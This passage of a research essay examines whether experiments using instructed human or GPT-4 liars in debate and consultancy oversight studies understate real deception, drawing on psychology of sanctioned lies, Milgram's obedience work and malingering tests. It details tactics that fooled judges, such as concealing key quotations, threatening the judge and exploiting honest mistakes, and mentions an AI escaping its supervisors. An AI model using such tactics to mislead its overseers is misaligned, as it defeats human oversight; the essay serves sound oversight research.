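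Barnes described one such strategy to Filan, in which a debater ignores the physics and tells the judge that he will suffer horribly unless he picks the debater's answer. She and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, had thought of this, but the team's experiments assumed that judges would follow their instructions. Someone playing a part in a physics debate is unlikely to make such a threat, even if the experimenters have firmly told them to win.

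## Controlled studies with hired debaters and consultants

The physics debates and chess games turned up some lies that work, but there were too few debates and games to show how often. Three studies from New York University give rates. They all use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Someone who has read the story argues for one of two answers, and a judge who has at most skimmed it chooses between them. The arguments didn't help judges in the first two studies, but in the third, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

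### Freelancers paid to mislead

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers through Upwork, a freelancing website, for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They chose the writers from 112 applicants, partly by rating how convincing the applicants' trial arguments were. Each writer read a story and argued for one answer per question in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations. About half of the assigned answers were wrong.

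Writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus for each judge they persuaded, which was 10 cents if they argued for the right answer and 50 cents if they argued for a wrong one. Five judges' votes set the bonus on each question, so a writer could earn up to $2.50 for defending a wrong answer and up to 50 cents for defending the right one.

This is a strong incentive to mislead, but it isn't quite an instruction to lie, because the team didn't tell writers which answer was right until the judges had voted. Someone who has read the whole story will usually know which answer is right, but the team had deliberately picked wrong answers that tempted earlier readers. Some writers may therefore have believed what they wrote, and others could tell themselves that they might be right. A writer with scruples would probably find this easier than defending an answer they knew was wrong.

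The main judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the story, shown by itself, with the writers' quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each right answer. Depending on how the team had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations, and 68–72% with quotations and arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some only after finding them too misleading.

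The writers of these arguments never responded to each other, which might explain the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired new freelancers (the paper gives both ten and twelve as the number) to write rebuttals to the existing arguments. A rebuttal defending the right answer earned its writer 20 cents for each judge who chose that answer. A rebuttal defending a wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge who chose that answer or abstained, so its writer only had to create doubt.

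In one example, which the team picked at random, an alien ship has captured some people and wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer was that the masters were bounty hunters, though the story mentions none. The first writer argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. The second called the honest argument "deceptive" because it left out the masters' ill intent.

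The judges, 16 freelancers who had done best in a pilot, had five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after reading the first arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. When the team made abstaining more profitable, judges made between four and five right choices for every wrong one, whether or not they saw arguments.

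### How good the misleading arguments were

A null result can't be a false pass, because if the writers on the wrong side held back, better liars would presumably have made the arguments even less useful. The two studies still offer some evidence about whether writers held back. Parrish and colleagues rated the arguments for four of the stories on a ten-point scale, giving a low rating if they could think of a more convincing argument for the same answer. This comes close to measuring whether the writer had done as well as possible.

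Raters gave first-round arguments an average score of 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones. The gap was wider for rebuttals, at 7.9 and 7.1, but two raters scoring the same argument typically differed by more than that gap. The raters point out that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a reader can more easily imagine a different misleading argument than a different accurate one. When an answer was plainly false, its defenders quoted facts out of context or lied.

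By this measure, freelancers who were paid extra to mislead argued nearly as well as others who argued for the truth. This is evidence against a large effect of residual honesty in short written arguments. But the raters could only compare an argument with the best one they could think of themselves. If neither the raters nor the writers were practised liars, both would have missed the same strong lies.

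It is less clear why judges got no benefit. They could look things up in the story, so they may not have needed the arguments. It may also have mattered that they couldn't ask questions. A third possibility is that debaters argue more carefully when they know the opponent may always get another turn. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* suggests that rebuttal isn't essential, at least for language models. In that 2024 study, judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, and their accuracy rose as the debaters improved, even when the debaters couldn't rebut each other.

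### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed all three conditions. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The researchers also used harder questions, which most readers had gotten wrong when given 45 seconds but all readers had gotten right when given unlimited time.

The 19 participants alternated between debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations. Consultants got twice as much because they had no opponent to share the space with. The software highlighted real quotations, so a liar could misdescribe the story but couldn't pass off invented text as a quotation from it.

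Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round. If a judge's final probability for the right answer was $p$ and the judge had chosen to continue $t$ times, the score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who stopped at 50% without any discussion scored −1. One who reached 90% after continuing twice scored about −0.25. Each debater scored $\log_2 q$, where $q$ was the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. The team ranked participants by average score on separate leaderboards for judging, defending right answers and defending wrong ones. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score. The team describes no cash bonus for debaters, so the only reward it reports for lying successfully is a better rank.

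A leaderboard for defending wrong answers encourages debaters to see deceiving well as part of the job, but this scoring rule also discourages risky lies. Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer a 50% chance, which scores −1 for the liar. A bold false claim will raise that to 90% if the judge believes it, for a score of −0.15, but lower it to 1% if the opponent exposes it, for a score of −6.64. The claim therefore improves the liar's average score only if it works at least 87% of the time. An adversary who only wanted the judge to choose wrongly would take the risk at anything better than even odds. Debaters who avoid bold lies may therefore be protecting their rank, which could inflate the judges' accuracy just as a moral reluctance to lie would.

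### How often judges were right

The main results are below, with the earlier estimate of 88% for honest human consultants.

| Expert | Format | Sessions | Judge right | Expert honest | Expert dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | – | – |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 74% | 87% |

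The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The team developed consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so participants had less experience with it than with debate. It's hard to say which way this biased the comparison, because both the liars and the judges were new to consultancy. Debate also had less room to improve than its 84% accuracy suggests. Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, and the team estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time.

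Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and the judges' scores suggest that consultancy was more harmful than their accuracy alone indicates. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies, but would have scored −1 by declaring 50% at the start and leaving. Talking to a consultant therefore lowered the average score, partly because judges became confident in wrong answers. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, which were also shorter than consultancies (2.7 rounds versus 4.0).

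### What the mistakes can reveal

The team read every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and recorded what went wrong. The percentages they report are consistent with 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the liar appealed to a false intuition. A third of the failed debates ended too early, either after a single round or immediately after the judge switched sides. Stopping that early removes the main advantage of debate, because the honest debater cannot answer the argument that persuaded the judge.

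About 19 of the 25 failed consultancies involved a dishonest consultant, and in 13 of those the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of the consultant. So roughly two thirds of the successful deceptions depended at least partly on concealment, which even people who dislike lying might be good at.

This analysis can't measure how much liars held back, because it covers only sessions in which the judge was wrong. Liars who held back would mostly appear in the 130 or so debates and the dishonest consultancies that judges got right.

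### GPT-4 as a dishonest consultant

GPT-4 was much worse than the human consultants at misleading judges. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong one, compared with 60% when a person did. With about 40 sessions in each group, this gap is unlikely to be chance. Judges also did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one, though that 13-point difference could easily be chance.

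Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie knew which side it was on, but could never be as certain when it was honest. In feedback sessions, participants advised each other to ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or to ask it about the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying.

Lack of skill explains some of this. GPT-4 kept repeating itself, and 26% of the text it quoted in consultancies had already appeared, compared with 2% for people. But its developers had also trained it to be helpful and honest, and the prompt may not have overcome that training. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to argue persuasively and never concede its answer, but also to support every statement with evidence and logical reasoning. They didn't tell it when its answer was wrong or explicitly permit it to lie.

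The GPT-4 sessions are close to a real example of a false pass. A developer who had tested the two methods only on GPT-4 would have concluded that consultancy was about as safe as debate, but with human liars it did ten points worse. If those people held back, their results could hide a further gap in the same way.

The team argues, more hopefully, that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as experts become more skilful. This is plausible, but people and GPT-4 differed in willingness to deceive as well as in skill, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The rise in debate accuracy from 78% to 84% was also not statistically significant. Later studies, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), have focused on models.

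### Signs of effort, norms and conscience

At least one dishonest debater did "give up too easily", as the team feared. The judge still had 25% confidence in this debater's answer when the debater appealed to the judge's kindness instead of defending the aliens' royal family. The judge's confidence ended at 1%, which lowered the debater's score from −2 to −6.64. A debater who cared about the leaderboard would have kept arguing. A co-author of the study later wrote in an online discussion that it is difficult to make sure everyone is patient and trying their hardest, even when they are all in the same room. Each debate took about two person-hours.

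Norms about lying are easier to see in the judges' behavior than in the liars'. Judges tend to turn against debaters caught lying, though nobody told them to, and this gives debaters a selfish reason to avoid falsehoods. It also means a dishonest debater can win without saying anything false, by pointing out an honest debater's mistake. In a debate about the story "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater misread the text and said that some stolen emeralds were on Jupiter when they were on Mars. The opponent, who was defending the wrong answer, quoted the passage and called this a lie. The opponent won, and the judge later mentioned being "caught in a flat-out lie" as sufficient reason to vote that way.

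In the feedback sessions, participants openly approved of deception by consultants. They advised dishonest consultants to seem cooperative or to deny that contrary evidence existed, and advised judges to guard against them by demanding long quotations from the beginning and end of the story, asking for the text around a suspicious quotation, and not trusting a consultant merely for being responsive. A consultant who heard this advice could hardly think that concealing a passage was against the rules. But the sessions began only after participants had debated for some time, so many of the debates took place before they heard it.

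The liars in Michael and colleagues' study had little reason to feel guilty, since a deceived judge lost no money. Workers judging for Parrish and colleagues missed a 40-cent bonus whenever they chose wrongly, though the writers may not have known this. If anything, Michael and colleagues' participants had a reason to be considerate, because they worked together. When one consultant mentioned "poking" the judge on Slack, the judge apologized for putting the session off. Taking turns as liar and judge may also have made lying feel more like part of a game than a betrayal. The study didn't vary any of these conditions, so it can't show how much conscience mattered.

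Long-term deception was also unlikely, because participants couldn't officially learn who else had been in a session until they had filled in their feedback forms.

### The spy and the invoice

"The Cool War", the story used in the consultancy about the Russian spy, rules out only a few of his possible motives. The spy, Pashkov, pockets an invoice for ammunition while visiting the two Cubans who buy his arms. He later drops it in a stolen car so that the authorities will blame them. After their arrest, the Cubans say they have been "framed by a fat little Russian". The wrong answer in the consultancy was that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble for the Americans.

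For four speeches, the consultant relied on Pashkov's remark that he favours any disturbance near the United States. One quotation included him pocketing the invoice, but neither side commented on it. The judge stayed at 50%, then asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer and insisted on a highlighted quotation.

The consultant replied that the only evidence that came to mind was the Cubans' arrest. The consultant had used much of the quotation allowance on a conversation between Pashkov and his plastic surgeon, so the highlighted quotation broke off at "and a cache". The consultant typed out the rest of the sentence, about small arms and ammunition, and added that Pashkov realizes "his partners were captured". The consultant said that anyone defending the other answer would have to "spin" the quotation, and that this would be hard to do convincingly.

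The judge then moved to 70% for the wrong answer. The quotation had stopped within fifty words of the Cubans' claim that Pashkov framed them. Later, the consultant summarized the plot and quoted a passage that begins fewer than thirty words after Pashkov drops the invoice. The judge asked for the opening and ending of the story, as the feedback sessions recommended, but neither mentions the invoice. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, despite suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence.

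At least three explanations fit:

- The consultant may have given real evidence out of honesty or fair play, since claiming that there was none would have been easy.
- It may have been a tactic. The consultant admitted the weakest part of the opposing case, described the Cubans as Pashkov's partners, and stopped just before the line that would have settled the question. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose as a result.
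- The consultant may have missed or forgotten the frame-up. Several speeches complain that the story is confusing, and wasting the quotation allowance could be plain disorganization.

I think the two near misses make the second explanation more likely, because they seem unlikely to both occur by accident, but they don't establish it.

A debate on the same question supports it a little. The debater defending the wrong answer opened in almost the same words, so the same person probably wrote both. That debater never mentioned the frame-up either, but the opponent quoted the Cubans' complaint in the first speech and the dropped invoice in the third. The judge was at 70% for the wrong answer after the first round but finished at 99% for the right one.

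In another consultancy, the liar clearly concealed part of the story on purpose but still gave way. In the story, "Muck Man", convicts can shorten their sentences by becoming "changelings", people with bodies altered for work on other planets. The consultant had to argue that the main benefit of becoming one was superhuman powers. When the judge asked for a particular passage, the consultant quoted the words on either side of "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" but replaced that phrase with a paraphrase saying that few people wanted to become labourers.

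The judge noticed that the consultant had cut a sentence in half and demanded the full text. The consultant supplied it, and the judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 65% to 40% and then to 10%. A consultant willing to make that cut probably had no strong scruples about misleading the judge. The consultant may have supplied the missing words out of fairness, but refusing would have looked just as bad.

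Comparing liars with honest consultants should help, since a habit of candour ought to appear in both. In a consultancy about "The Soul Eaters", an honest consultant volunteered that parts of the other answer were true. The judge's confidence in the right answer then fell from 67% to 41% before recovering, and the consultant apologized for trying to be fair. The consultant in "The Cool War" conceded something only when asked. But these were probably different people discussing different stories, and one pair of sessions can't establish a pattern.

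Michael and colleagues also print few dishonest consultancies to compare. They print five randomly chosen human consultancies, in which all the consultants happen to be honest. The only two dishonest ones they print, "The Cool War" and "Muck Man", were selected to illustrate particular points. After every session, debaters filled in a form about why they had won or lost, how accurately each side had represented the story, and how well each had used the evidence. The form had no question about whether they had thought of a better lie and decided not to tell it.

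## Ordered lies and chosen lies in the psychology laboratory

Psychologists who study deception have a similar worry about their own participants. They need to know which statements are lies, and the easiest way is to tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth. They call a lie sanctioned if an experimenter ordered or approved it, and unsanctioned if the liar chose to tell it. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) sets out the usual criticisms that participants are not experienced deceivers and that lying at an experimenter's request may differ in kind from lying in ordinary social life.

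People told to lie in an experiment have little reason to feel guilty, since the experimenter has taken responsibility for the lie. They also usually risk nothing by failing and gain nothing by succeeding. These conditions could bias an oversight experiment in opposite directions. The liars could be harder to catch because they may feel less of the guilt and fear that can give a liar away, but they could also be easier to catch because they have less reason to prepare a good lie.

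### Two direct comparisons

Feeley and deTurck (1998), in *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, compared ordered and chosen lies among 93 students who had to unscramble anagrams. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups, and in two of them a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers) drew the students into looking at the answers. The experimenter asked one group of cheaters to hide the cheating by lying about their high score, and gave the other group no instructions about what to say. An interviewer then asked all the students how they had solved the anagrams. Both groups of cheaters had done the same thing wrong, so the main difference between them was the order to lie.

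Students who chose to lie made fewer speech errors and hesitated less than those told to lie. They also looked at the interviewer less and referred less to other people. If guilt made liars stumble, the students who chose to lie should have stumbled more. Perhaps the students told to lie found it awkward to perform a lie for an experimenter who knew the truth. Students without instructions were also free to confess, so those who lied may have been the ones most comfortable with lying. With about 31 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations.

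Two years earlier, Feeley (1996), in *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception*, had found no difference. He randomly assigned people to tell the truth, a sanctioned lie or an unsanctioned lie. The three groups reported similar levels of nervousness, involvement and effort to manage the impression they made, and interviewers noticed no differences in their behavior. Feeley concluded that this supports using sanctioned lies in research. But the interviewers couldn't tell the liars from the truth tellers either, so their impressions were probably too crude to separate two kinds of liar. The later study used coders working from videotape, which may be why it found differences that an interviewer would miss.

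### Do higher stakes make lies easier to catch?

Much more evidence comes from comparing studies in which liars had different amounts to lose. Some psychologists expect serious lies to be easier to catch because strong emotions show in a liar's face and voice. Hartwig and Bond (2014) tested this idea in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* by pooling 144 samples with more than 9,000 people. In each sample, researchers had tried to separate lies from truths statistically using at least two cues, such as hesitations or the amount of detail in a story.

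The typical correlation between lying and the best combination of cues was 0.52. This is too optimistic, because the researchers fitted each combination to lies they already knew about. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 on new statements. A correlation $r$ corresponds to a gap between liars and truth tellers of

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

standard deviations, which is 0.93 when $r = 0.42$. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages classifies about 68% of statements correctly. That is well above the 54% that people manage unaided, but a person meeting a stranger doesn't have a large set of similar lies to calibrate against.

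The stakes made almost no difference to how detectable the lies were. The correlation was 0.54 in the 86 samples where liars had no motive beyond the experimenter's instruction, 0.48 in the 41 with moderate motivation, and 0.55 in the 16 with high motivation. The highly motivated lies were all told spontaneously in natural settings, mostly to cover up a crime, so Hartwig and Bond were comparing ordered lies with chosen ones as well as low stakes with high. Students were as easy to catch as other people, and strong emotion made no significant difference. Relative to its average, detectability also varied less between samples than the effects in 300 of 355 other areas of social psychology.

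This is the best evidence that an experimenter's order doesn't make lies much easier or harder to catch, but it can't rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the variation between samples gives a 95% range of about 0.46 to 0.63 for the highly motivated lies, which is an accuracy of about 70% to 79% before any correction for optimistic fitting, compared with 74% for the unmotivated lies. The natural lies may also be unrepresentative. Researchers can include a real lie only if somebody has established that it was a lie, so the most successful ones are probably missing.

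Other evidence suggests that motivation does matter. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) examined 158 possible signs of lying. Most had no link with lying, but liars and truth tellers differed more when people were motivated to succeed and when the lie concealed a wrongdoing. *The gap between reality and research*, a review of work on policing, argues that people detect lies better than chance in police settings when researchers study detection under realistic conditions.

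The conflict may arise because high stakes also affect people who are telling the truth. An innocent suspect has good reason to be nervous. In Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006), the meta-analysis behind the 54% figure, motivated speakers seemed more deceptive whether or not they were lying. Something similar could happen in a debate, where the honest side also wants to win.

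### Motivated liars in writing

The average across studies may also hide opposite effects of motivation on what liars say and how they say it. Hartwig and Bond describe a 1983 experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis in which motivated liars were easier to catch when judges could see their nonverbal behavior but harder when judges had only their words. Later experiments that motivated people in other ways found similar results. Hartwig and Bond tested motivation and the mix of cues separately, so their null result doesn't contradict this pattern.

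Judges in the debate studies at New York University saw only written text. If the 1983 result applies there, a debater with little reason to win would write lies that are easier to catch than a motivated deceiver's. This could be true even though motivation has no effect on average.

Knowing a speaker's motives also helps judges directly. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, created an incentive that predicted who would lie. Judges who knew each speaker's incentive and saw the speaker's behavior distinguished lies from truths almost perfectly. Outside the laboratory, people can often ask who would gain from a false answer. In a debate experiment this question is useless because both debaters gain by persuading the judge. Someone supervising an AI system might be in the same position if they didn't know what the system was trying to achieve. If they did know, this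 kind of experiment would make their job look harder than it is.

### What participants think the experimenter wants

Participants respond to the whole experiment, not only to the instruction to lie. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter hopes to find. He thought that most participants want to be good subjects, so they try to work out the experiment's purpose and help it succeed.

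Orne discovered how far this cooperation goes when he tried to invent a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random numbers, with 224 sums on each sheet, and left the room. After five and a half hours, the participants were still working and the experimenter gave up. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They carried on for hours, and many said afterwards that they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar.

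In an oversight experiment, the same desire to help could make people better or worse liars. A debater who thinks the researchers want to find the flaws in debate will look hard for a winning lie, as the OpenAI team did with its physics questions. A debater who thinks the researchers hope debate will work might help by losing, without having to disobey an instruction. Debaters could infer which result the researchers prefer from the project's title, a remark during training or the researchers' evident pleasure when an honest debater wins.

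Participants also assume that the experimenter won't let anybody come to harm. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment*, asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands and throw acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions protected everyone. Five of six hypnotized participts did all of this, and so did all six people in a comparison group told to fake hypnosis. Participants said afterwards that they had been sure the experimenters had made the tasks safe.

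The people faking hypnosis had permission to deceive, and they played the part at least as fully as the hypnotized people they were imitating. Their trust in the experimenter made this easier. A debater told to mislead a judge may likewise assume that the researchers have made sure no judge will be harmed, and so have few scruples about telling a bold lie. This is some evidence against residual honesty, at least where conscience is the cause. It doesn't show that instructed liars are skilled, because throwing what seems to be acid takes nerve but little planning.

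### The dispute over role-playing

In the 1960s, social psychologists often deceived participants about the purpose of their experiments. In *Human Use of Human Subjects* (1967), Herbert Kelman objected that this was often wrong and would eventually make participants suspicious of everything researchers told them. He proposed that psychologists try role-playing instead. Participants would know that the situation was artificial but would act as though it were real.

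Jonathan Freedman (1969) replied in *Role Playing: Psychology by Consensus* that role players show only how people think they would behave. Psychologists would have little need for experiments if people already knew how they would actually behave.

Direct comparisons produced evidence for both sides. Greenberg (1967), in *Role Playing: An Alternative to Deception?*, had students imagine that they were waiting for electric shocks and asked whether they would rather wait alone or with others. The results were broadly similar to those from an earlier experiment in which students had expected real shocks. Willis and Willis (1970), in *Role Playing Versus Deception*, found that role players reproduced the main effect of a deception experiment but not a subtler interaction between two of its conditions. Role players seem most likely to reproduce results that most people would guess.

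Freedman's objection applies only partly to instructed adversaries, because they actually try to deceive someone instead of imagining it. The judge doesn't know the answer and ends up believing something false if the lie works. A successful lie is therefore real deception, and only the liar's motive is role-played. Suppose experimenters tell a debater to act like an AI system that wants to escape its supervisors' control. The debater has to guess what such a system would do, and may copy a film villain who lies at every opportunity instead of building trust first. Asking someone to win a particular debate avoids most of this guesswork.

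### Orders and conscience

Stanley Milgram's experiments are the best-known evidence that people will obey orders that go against their conscience. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the experimenter told 40 men to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, although many sweated, trembled or protested. Milgram had asked psychiatrists to predict the result, and they expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. Their error also shows that people can be very bad at predicting the outcome of an experiment they only imagine.

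If most people will obey an order to give someone apparently painful electric shocks, as in Milgram's experiments, they should readily obey an order to write a misleading account of a science fiction story. But critics, including Orne, questioned whether Milgram's participants believed in the shocks. The participants may have reasoned that no university would allow a volunteer to be tortured. In a later survey, 56% of them said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought the shocks probably were. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) draws on an unpublished analysis in Milgram's archive and reports that people who fully believed in the shocks were less likely to obey.

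Doubt that the shocks were real can't fully explain the obedience. Sheridan and King (1972), in *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim*, had students give real shocks to a puppy they could see, and 20 of the 26 students continued to the end. But Mixon (1972), in *Instead of Deception*, had people act out Milgram's procedure and could greatly raise or lower obedience by changing how clear it was that something had gone wrong. Milgram's subjects therefore seem to have both submitted to orders and trusted that the experimenter had things under control. Which was stronger may not matter much for a debate experiment, because either would make people more willing to lie.

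In another of Milgram's variations, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were raising the voltage, which they found easier than openly refusing.

A debater who dislikes lying is in a similar position. Openly refusing to defend the wrong answer would be awkward, but the debater can easily leave out the most misleading argument without anyone seeing. Experimenters who check only that debaters argued for their assigned answers would count this debater as obedient, along with those who tried their hardest.

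### From short answers to long arguments

Most laboratory lies are brief answers about a feeling, an opinion or a recent event, usually given aloud. This research relies less on visible behavior than critics sometimes suggest. In Hartwig and Bond's samples, visible cues made up on average a fifth of the cues that researchers used, while the content of speech made up almost half. But a short alibi is very different in content from a written case for a wrong answer. Someone lying about an anagram score needs a plausible story, whereas a dishonest debater has to search 5,000 words for passages that support a false reading and anticipate what the opponent will quote.

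Readers of a written lie can't see most of the behavior that guilt might affect, so the experimenter's approval should help the liar mainly by making fabrication feel acceptable. The lack of a personal motive probably weakens written lies more than spoken ones, because finding the best misleading passage takes work that a bored participant can skip.

Differences in questioning make the comparison even harder. Hartwig and Bond grouped all interviews together, but they note that strategic questions can increase the differences between liars and truth tellers. The judges in the consultancies used such a strategy when they demanded long quotations. Their success against a liar would depend on how well the liar had prepared for the questions, so an average over ordinary interviews cannot predict it.

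Random assignment also makes some people lie who would never have chosen to. Outside the laboratory, poor liars can stick to the truth. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 can deceive a judge 60% of the time and the other 70 can do so only 30% of the time. If experimenters assign liars at random, judges will fall for 39% of the lies. If only the 30 skilled liars choose to lie, judges will fall for 60%, although nobody has become better at lying. Parrish and colleagues reduced this problem by hiring writers whose trial arguments were convincing. An experimenter who recruits whoever is available will measure how well the average person lies, even though that person may seldom choose to lie.

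## People told to fake illness compared with people who really fake it

Psychologists also tell people to deceive when they develop tests for malingering, which is inventing or exaggerating symptoms for gain, such as compensation, drugs or a lighter sentence. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026) gives malingering rates from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic settings. Malingerers rarely admit to faking, so researchers often try out a new test on healthy people told to fake. Clinicians then use it on people who may be faking for their own reasons. Oversight experiments with instructed adversaries also depend on inferring from people told to deceive to those who deceive for their own reasons, but malingering researchers can sometimes check this inference by finding out who was really faking.

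### Two ways to try out a test

In a simulation design, researchers randomly tell some people to fake an illness and others to answer honestly. The researchers know who is faking, and the two groups should otherwise be alike. But the fakers lie because they were told to and have little at stake, whereas real malingerers fake despite being asked to be honest. *A Laboratory Word Memory Test Analogue Differentiates Intentional Feigning from True Responding* adds that people who malinger in lawsuits are more likely to have prepared or received professional coaching.

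In a known-groups design, researchers compare people who already seem to be faking, for example in a prison, with people who seem to be genuinely ill. The fakers have real motives for faking, but someone has to identify them from an interview, a medical history or an expert's opinion, any of which can be wrong.

Both designs usually report a test's sensitivity, which is the share of fakers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest people it clears. *Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing* (Sollman and Berry, 2011) pooled studies of five tests for faked memory loss and similar problems. It updated Vickery's 2001 review of 32 earlier studies, *Detection of inadequate effort on neuropsychological testing*. Average sensitivity was 69% and average specificity was 90%. At those rates, about 87% of the people flagged will be fakers if half of those tested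 are faking, but only about 27% will be if 5% are faking.

### The choice of honest people

A test for faked illness can look better than it is if researchers compare fakers with healthy people instead of genuine patients. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) pooled 73 studies of the MMPI-2, a true-or-false personality questionnaire. The questionnaire's F scale counts answers that healthy people rarely give. Fakers scored 4.05 standard deviations above healthy people on this scale, but only 2.21 above genuine patients. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is halfway between the two groups' averages, the scale would classify about 98% of people correctly in the first comparison and 87% in the second.

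Genuine patients also give unusual answers, and some disorders produce more of them than others. On the F scale, people faking schizophrenia scored 3.00 standard deviations above people who had it. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the gap was 1.18, which by the same calculation allows only about 72% of people to be classified correctly. Rogers and colleagues warn that comparisons with healthy people may be "highly inflated".

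This inflation has nothing to do with whether the fakers were following instructions. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers have to compare instructed fakers and real fakers each with similar honest people. Most of the fakers in the meta-analysis were instructed, but Rogers and colleagues include a 2002 study by Lewis, Simcox and Berry that compared 24 forensic patients whom a structured interview had classified as probable fakers with 31 who seemed honest. The four effects on the MMPI-2's validity scales ranged from 2.53 to 3.29, all above 2.21, the largest average effect for fakers compared with patients. The real fakers in that study were, if anything, easier to detect than instructed ones.

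### A cut-off taken into prison

De Marchi and Balboni (2018), in *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, ran both designs among male prisoners in northern Italy and got the opposite result. Their tests included the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), a questionnaire on which higher scores suggest faking. For the simulation design, they took prisoners with no psychiatric history and told 35 to fake a mental illness and 36 to answer honestly.

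The known groups consisted of 57 prisoners who all had a psychiatric diagnosis and were told to answer honestly. The researchers treated 35 as genuine patients because their problems had begun before prison and they reported many symptoms on a general checklist. The other 22 were suspected malingerers, who had been diagnosed only in prison and reported few symptoms on the checklist.

Suppose a test developer has only the simulation groups. The instructed fakers averaged 37.5 on the SIMS, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the honest controls averaged 9.2, with a standard deviation of 5.8. A sensible cut-off $c$ lies equally many standard deviations from both averages:

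$$\frac{37.5-c}{8.8}=\frac{c-9.2}{5.8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c\approx 20.4.$$

That is 1.94 standard deviations from each average. If the scores follow bell curves, the test will flag 97% of the instructed fakers and 3% of the honest controls.

The suspected malingerers also averaged 20.4, so this cut-off would miss about 11 of the 22. The genuine patients averaged 15.1 with a standard deviation of 11.9, so about a third of them would score above the cut-off. The table compares these estimates with the percentages that De Marchi and Balboni observed at the SIMS's usual cut-off of 14.

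| Group | Average score | Flagged at 14 (observed) | Flagged at 20.4 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fakers | 37.5 | 100% | 97% |
| Honest controls | 9.2 | 17% | 3% |
| Suspected malingerers | 20.4 | 77% | 50% |
| Genuine patients | 15.1 | 51% | 33% |

(At 14, the bell curves come within about six points of each observed percentage, so the estimates for 20.4 should be roughly right.)

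The lower cut-off flags 17 of the 22 suspected malingerers, but also 18 of the 35 genuine patients. Among these 57 prisoners, a flag therefore raises the chance that someone is a suspected malingerer from 39% to only 49%.

No choice of cut-off would have helped much. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is chance. For the SIMS, it was 0.94 in the simulation and 0.55 in the known groups. For the other three scales, it was 0.77 to 0.93 in the simulation but 0.39 to 0.43 in the known groups, so the suspected malingerers tended to score slightly lower than the patients. De Marchi and Balboni report that the SIMS distinguished the suspected malingerers significantly from the patients, but a simple comparison of the two groups' average scores gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is weaker evidence than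 they suggest.

### Were the suspected malingerers really faking?

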